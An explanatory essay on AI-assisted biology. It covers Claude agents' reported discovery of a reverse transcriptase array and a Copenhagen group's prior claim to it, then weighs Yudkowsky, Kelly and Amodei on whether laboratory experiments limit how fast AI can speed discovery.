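About 950 copies of Claude searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases and selected 20 for closer study. People wrote the initial instructions and later carried out all the laboratory experiments. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, and Anthropic's claim of novelty concerned an array and an additional protein.

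Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his group had been studying the same systems for four years. His account appears in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), originally published in The New York Times. He first came across the enzymes in 2022, in unusually large viruses that infect bacteria, and he is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes them. His group had identified the array and the additional protein more than a year before the announcement, but had not published them. But they had given Claude drafts of a manuscript and of Mestre's dissertation while using it for writing and programming.

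Mestre worries that Anthropic trained later models on this material. The company replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists could not access them. Mestre concedes that the overlap could be a coincidence, because everyone in the field does similar work. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, confirmed that he had been discussing the systems with Mestre for years.

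The Copenhagen group had already found the systems, but they may have been new to Claude. If Anthropic's account is right, Claude found a pattern in public data that no published paper had reported, and the Copenhagen group's earlier work is independent evidence that the pattern is real. If Mestre's drafts did influence Claude, the two findings are not independent, and their agreement is much weaker evidence. Anthropic did not describe its exact prompts, and publishing them with the agents' full records would help settle the question. Repeating the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre shared his drafts would be a stronger test.

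Even on Anthropic's account, Claude depended on other people's laboratory work. The sequences came from DNA that researchers had collected from oceans, soil and other habitats. Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five example reverse transcriptases to start from. The agents wrote the search software, noticed the array, and found data from a 2022 experiment showing that infected microbes produce large amounts of RNA from it. Mestre's group had analysed the same experiment.

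ART's function is still unknown, though Anthropic reports that early experiments suggest it may be programmable, as CRISPR is. A database search was enough to notice the array, but finding out how it works requires changing its parts and observing what happens.

### Whether experiments limit the pace of discovery

People disagreed about how far thinking can replace experiments before language models existed. In his 2008 essay *That Alien Message*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, imagined a civilisation that receives a message from outside its universe, a little at a time, with years to think about each part. The civilisation works out the senders' physics from very little data. Yudkowsky argued that people use evidence very inefficiently. He claimed that a perfect reasoner watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though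 perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued the opposite in the same year. He gave the name "thinkism" to the belief that greater intelligence can solve such problems by thought alone. In his view, no mind could work out how the human body functions by reading all the literature and thinking about it, because the necessary data do not exist yet. He added that experiments on living things can go no faster than the biological processes they study.

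Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a position between these two in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He accepted that the speed of the physical world, missing data and human institutions limit what intelligence can do, but still expected powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. One of his reasons was that much of this progress comes from a few discoveries that people could have made earlier. CRISPR, for example, was known for about 25 years before anyone used it to edit genes.

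A simple formula shows where they differ. If a project needs $W$ months of thinking and $n$ rounds of experiments that take $t$ months each, and AI makes the thinking $s$ times as fast, the project takes

$$T = \frac{W}{s} + nt$$

A project with 24 months of thinking and 24 one-month rounds of experiments takes 48 months. Making the thinking 100 times as fast cuts this only to about 24 months. To finish ten times as fast, the researchers would also have to manage with four rounds. Yudkowsky thinks a good enough reasoner would need very few rounds (a very small $n$). Kelly thinks $n$ has to stay large and nobody can much shorten the time per round, $t$. Amodei expects AI to reduce $n$ by choosing experiments better and to run more of them in parallel, but he expects some limit to remain.

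Yudkowsky's webcam example is about proposing a hypothesis, which takes less evidence than confirming one. Relativity changes the fall of an apple by less than one part in a billion, far too little for a webcam to detect. Proposing and confirming were also separate in the Ginkgo study. GPT-5 could suggest NMPs without an experiment, but the cheaper substitutes it tried for two of them failed, and only measurement showed which suggestions worked. According to Buntz, GPT-5's rounds used more than 29,000 mixtures, whereas Olsen's group tested 1,231. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because many of GPT-5's mixtures went into finding any recipe that worked and into making the robots more precise. GPT-5 is also far from the perfect reasoner Yudkowsky had in mind, so the number of experiments it used doesn't refute him, but it does mean that the study provides no evidence for a small $n$.

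The enzyme search fits his view better. The array was already in a public database, and if Claude found it unaided, a day of computing was enough to find something that most specialists had missed. Better use of existing data can also reduce the number of experiments needed, even when it doesn't replace them entirely. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes models that designed proteins to bind to 15 targets, with little human help beyond the initial prompt. More than 20% of the designs worked. At that rate, a laboratory that tests 20 designs has about a 99% chance of finding at least one that works. But the success rate for individual targets ranged from 90% to zero, and a laboratory would need another approach for targets where no design worked.

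Kelly is right that all these projects needed measurements that nobody could have derived from the literature. The Chalmers system made wrong predictions even though it drew on 60,000 recorded facts about one of the best-studied organisms in biology. Kelly's argument about the speed of experiments is weaker. The Ginkgo laboratory tested thousands of mixtures per round, so AI and robots can reduce the number of rounds even if they can't shorten each one. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes autonomous laboratories as built to remove the bottleneck of repeated experiments, but they remove only part of it, because each mixture generally had to react for 20 hours, however quickly the robots prepared it. Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty, whose company sells laboratory automation, told Buntz that she doesn't expect biology ever to do without laboratory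 experiments.

Amodei's position is the hardest to test, because it concerns the total time from an idea to a treatment, and none of these projects has produced a treatment. Mestre noticed the enzymes in 2022, and the work was still unpublished four years later, which suggests that noticing something is not always the slow part. Faster searching may also move the delay to the laboratory. The Chalmers team tested hypotheses about only five of the 16 amino acids on its list, and Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes validating AI-generated ideas as a new bottleneck in science.

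Drug development has the longest delays. Eric Kauderer-Abrams of Anthropic told Tech Brew (2025) that even very successful tools for designing drugs leave "90 steps" before a drug reaches the market. Amodei argues in his essay that clinical trials are often slow because the drugs barely work, and that better drugs would be easier to test. A trial needs only about a quarter as many patients to detect an effect twice as large. But a trial that measures five-year survival still has to follow its patients for five years, even if there are fewer of them.
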